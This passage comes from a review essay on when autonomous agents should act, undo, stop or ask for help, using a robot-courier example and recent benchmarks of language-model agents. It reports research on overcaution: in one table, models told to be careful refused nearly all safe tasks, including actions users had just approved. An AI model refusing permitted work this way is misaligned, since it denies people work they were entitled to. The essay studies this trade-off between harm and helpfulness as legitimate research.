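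Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows that acting causes harm. Its average regret approaches zero if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. As with the mentor algorithm, the cost rises exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Preferring actions that can be undone

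An agent may have a third option: trying something it can undo. Suppose the bridge either always holds or collapses at once. Choosing between the bridge and the road without evidence meant an expected loss of at least 24 in at least one of these two worlds. If the robot can first push a loaded trolley across, it learns which world it is in, and its only loss in either world is the 2 from the test. If the trolley were much lighter than the robot, a safe crossing would be weaker evidence that the bridge will hold the robot.

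*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what a software agent believes from what it has changed in the world. The agent's operator can always undo its beliefs by cutting back the record it works from, but can undo the effects of only some actions. The paper therefore sorts actions by how reversible their effects are, from those that change nothing, such as reading a file, to those that nobody can reasonably compensate for.

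Sorting the actions already requires knowledge of the environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns this knowledge from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. The courier could infer from other robots' records that no robot returns from the river, but its own records would contain no such case until it was too late. The method also has no formal regret guarantee.

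### Whether language-model agents stop when they should

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. A separate language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Telling the agents they could quit raised safety by only 0.17 on average. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the agents mostly abandoned tasks they would have handled badly. But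 every task was designed to be risky, so the test couldn't measure how often the same instruction would stop an agent from doing ordinary work.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026, *Designing for Doubt*) measured both kinds of error. They argue that developers reward agents for proceeding, since many tests give an agent zero whether it stops to ask or does serious damage. They propose "informed abstention", in which the agent holds back the next action, says what is missing, and asks, checks or hands the task to a person. The agent may lack information (such as which of a firm's two Sarahs a manager wants to give a bonus), confirmation that an earlier step worked, or permission.

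Seven models were tested on 120 hazardous scenarios, where the agent should stop, and 24 safe ones, where it had everything it needed. The table shows results for five of the models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of safe ones in which it did the job.

| Model | Told not to delay | Told to be careful | With checks outside the model |
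|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Instructions to be careful made GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse almost everything, including actions the user had just approved. The last column adds a program that intercepts each action, checks for missing fields, confirms the result, and uses another language model to judge whether the user has given permission. Adding this program was the most effective way to stop hazardous actions for every model.

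The comparison is somewhat biased against the instructions, though, because agents in the last condition also received an extra sentence telling them not to ask again for permission they already had. That addition could account for part of the recovery in the second figure. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one counts for about 4 points, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary. The checks also rely on people to specify what each tool requires, which is practical for a payroll system but much harder for hundreds of different tools.

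### Whether they ask good questions

Stopping is easier for an agent than finding out what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed facts or made the instructions ambiguous or contradictory. With complete information, models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had a tool for asking questions but had to judge when to use it, they solved 4–24%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for well-chosen questions improved its judgement, so training can reduce this weakness.

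*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. When facts were missing, 58–98% of the first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when the models had all the facts. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that wouldn't, so they hardly focused their questions on what mattered for the decision.

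Evidence from ordinary use is more favourable but less direct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including some with its programming agent, Claude Code. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, as tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The article also reports that only a tiny fraction of actions were irreversible. These counts don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

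### Whether a mentor is a model by another name

A mentor who tells the robot to take the road has usually predicted what would happen on the bridge, so the robot is still largely relying on an external model, the mentor's own. But the mentor's task is less demanding than a model's, because he only has to choose well in the states where the robot asks for help, and he may not be able to explain his choice. A model has to predict the results of actions, including ones nobody takes.

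The mentor can still be wrong. Suppose he trusts the inspector's old figure of 0.95 for the irreversible bridge when p is really 0.9, and so he always crosses. With unlimited deliveries and γ = 0.9, a robot that copies him perfectly has no regret relative to him, yet its expected discounted reward is 47.4 instead of the 60 it would get by taking the road. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor relied on to step in and prevent disasters may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. They consider it safer to trust him not to wander into such a sequence himself.

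People also give incomplete answers. In *From Questions to Decisions*, 19 participants had 79 sessions with the agents. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. Tests that rely on simulated users may therefore make asking for help look more effective than it is.

The mentor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor. If a firm runs 10,000 robot couriers that each make 100 deliveries a day and ask for help with a tenth of them, its mentors have to answer 100,000 questions a day. While a robot waits for an answer, it needs something safe to do.

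### Recognising the unfamiliar

To ask for help at the right time, an agent has to recognize when it is likely to fail. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a language model that estimates its own chance of success as it works and hands the task to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. The method depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. Suppose the courier loses 1 point for asking a question and 10 for a failed crossing. If it puts the risk of failure at 5%, its expected loss from crossing is 0.5 points, so it doesn't ask. But if the risk is really 30%, the expected loss is 3 points and it should have asked.

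The mentor algorithm of Plaut and colleagues avoids such estimates, but it needs exact distances between states. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If the robot judges similarity by river depth alone, it will cross without asking for help on the first icy night, because the river is at its usual depth and the state looks familiar.

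The robot's designer could add temperature, wind, traffic and the age of the planks to the description. Each addition supplies a missing feature but adds a dimension, and with ten dimensions the robot would ask about roughly half of its first million deliveries. To reduce the number of questions, the designer has to decide which features don't matter. That decision is a claim about how the bridge behaves, though a much weaker one than a value for p.

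### When doing nothing does harm

Abstention is safe only if delay does no serious harm. Suppose the road is closed and the parcel contains medicine, so that failing to deliver it today counts as −50. Staying at the depot earns −50 for certain. Crossing the recoverable bridge at p = 0.5 earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20 on average, so the robot should cross, although it would have preferred the road on an ordinary day. It should cross even at a lower p, as long as there is some chance of success.

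Stopping partway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. A robot that halts on a weak bridge to wait for advice is still in danger, and a program that quits after taking money from one account but before paying it into another leaves the money in neither. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining always earns 0, which excludes such cases. Someone has to work out beforehand where a real agent can safely stop, and that requires knowing something about what happens when it does.
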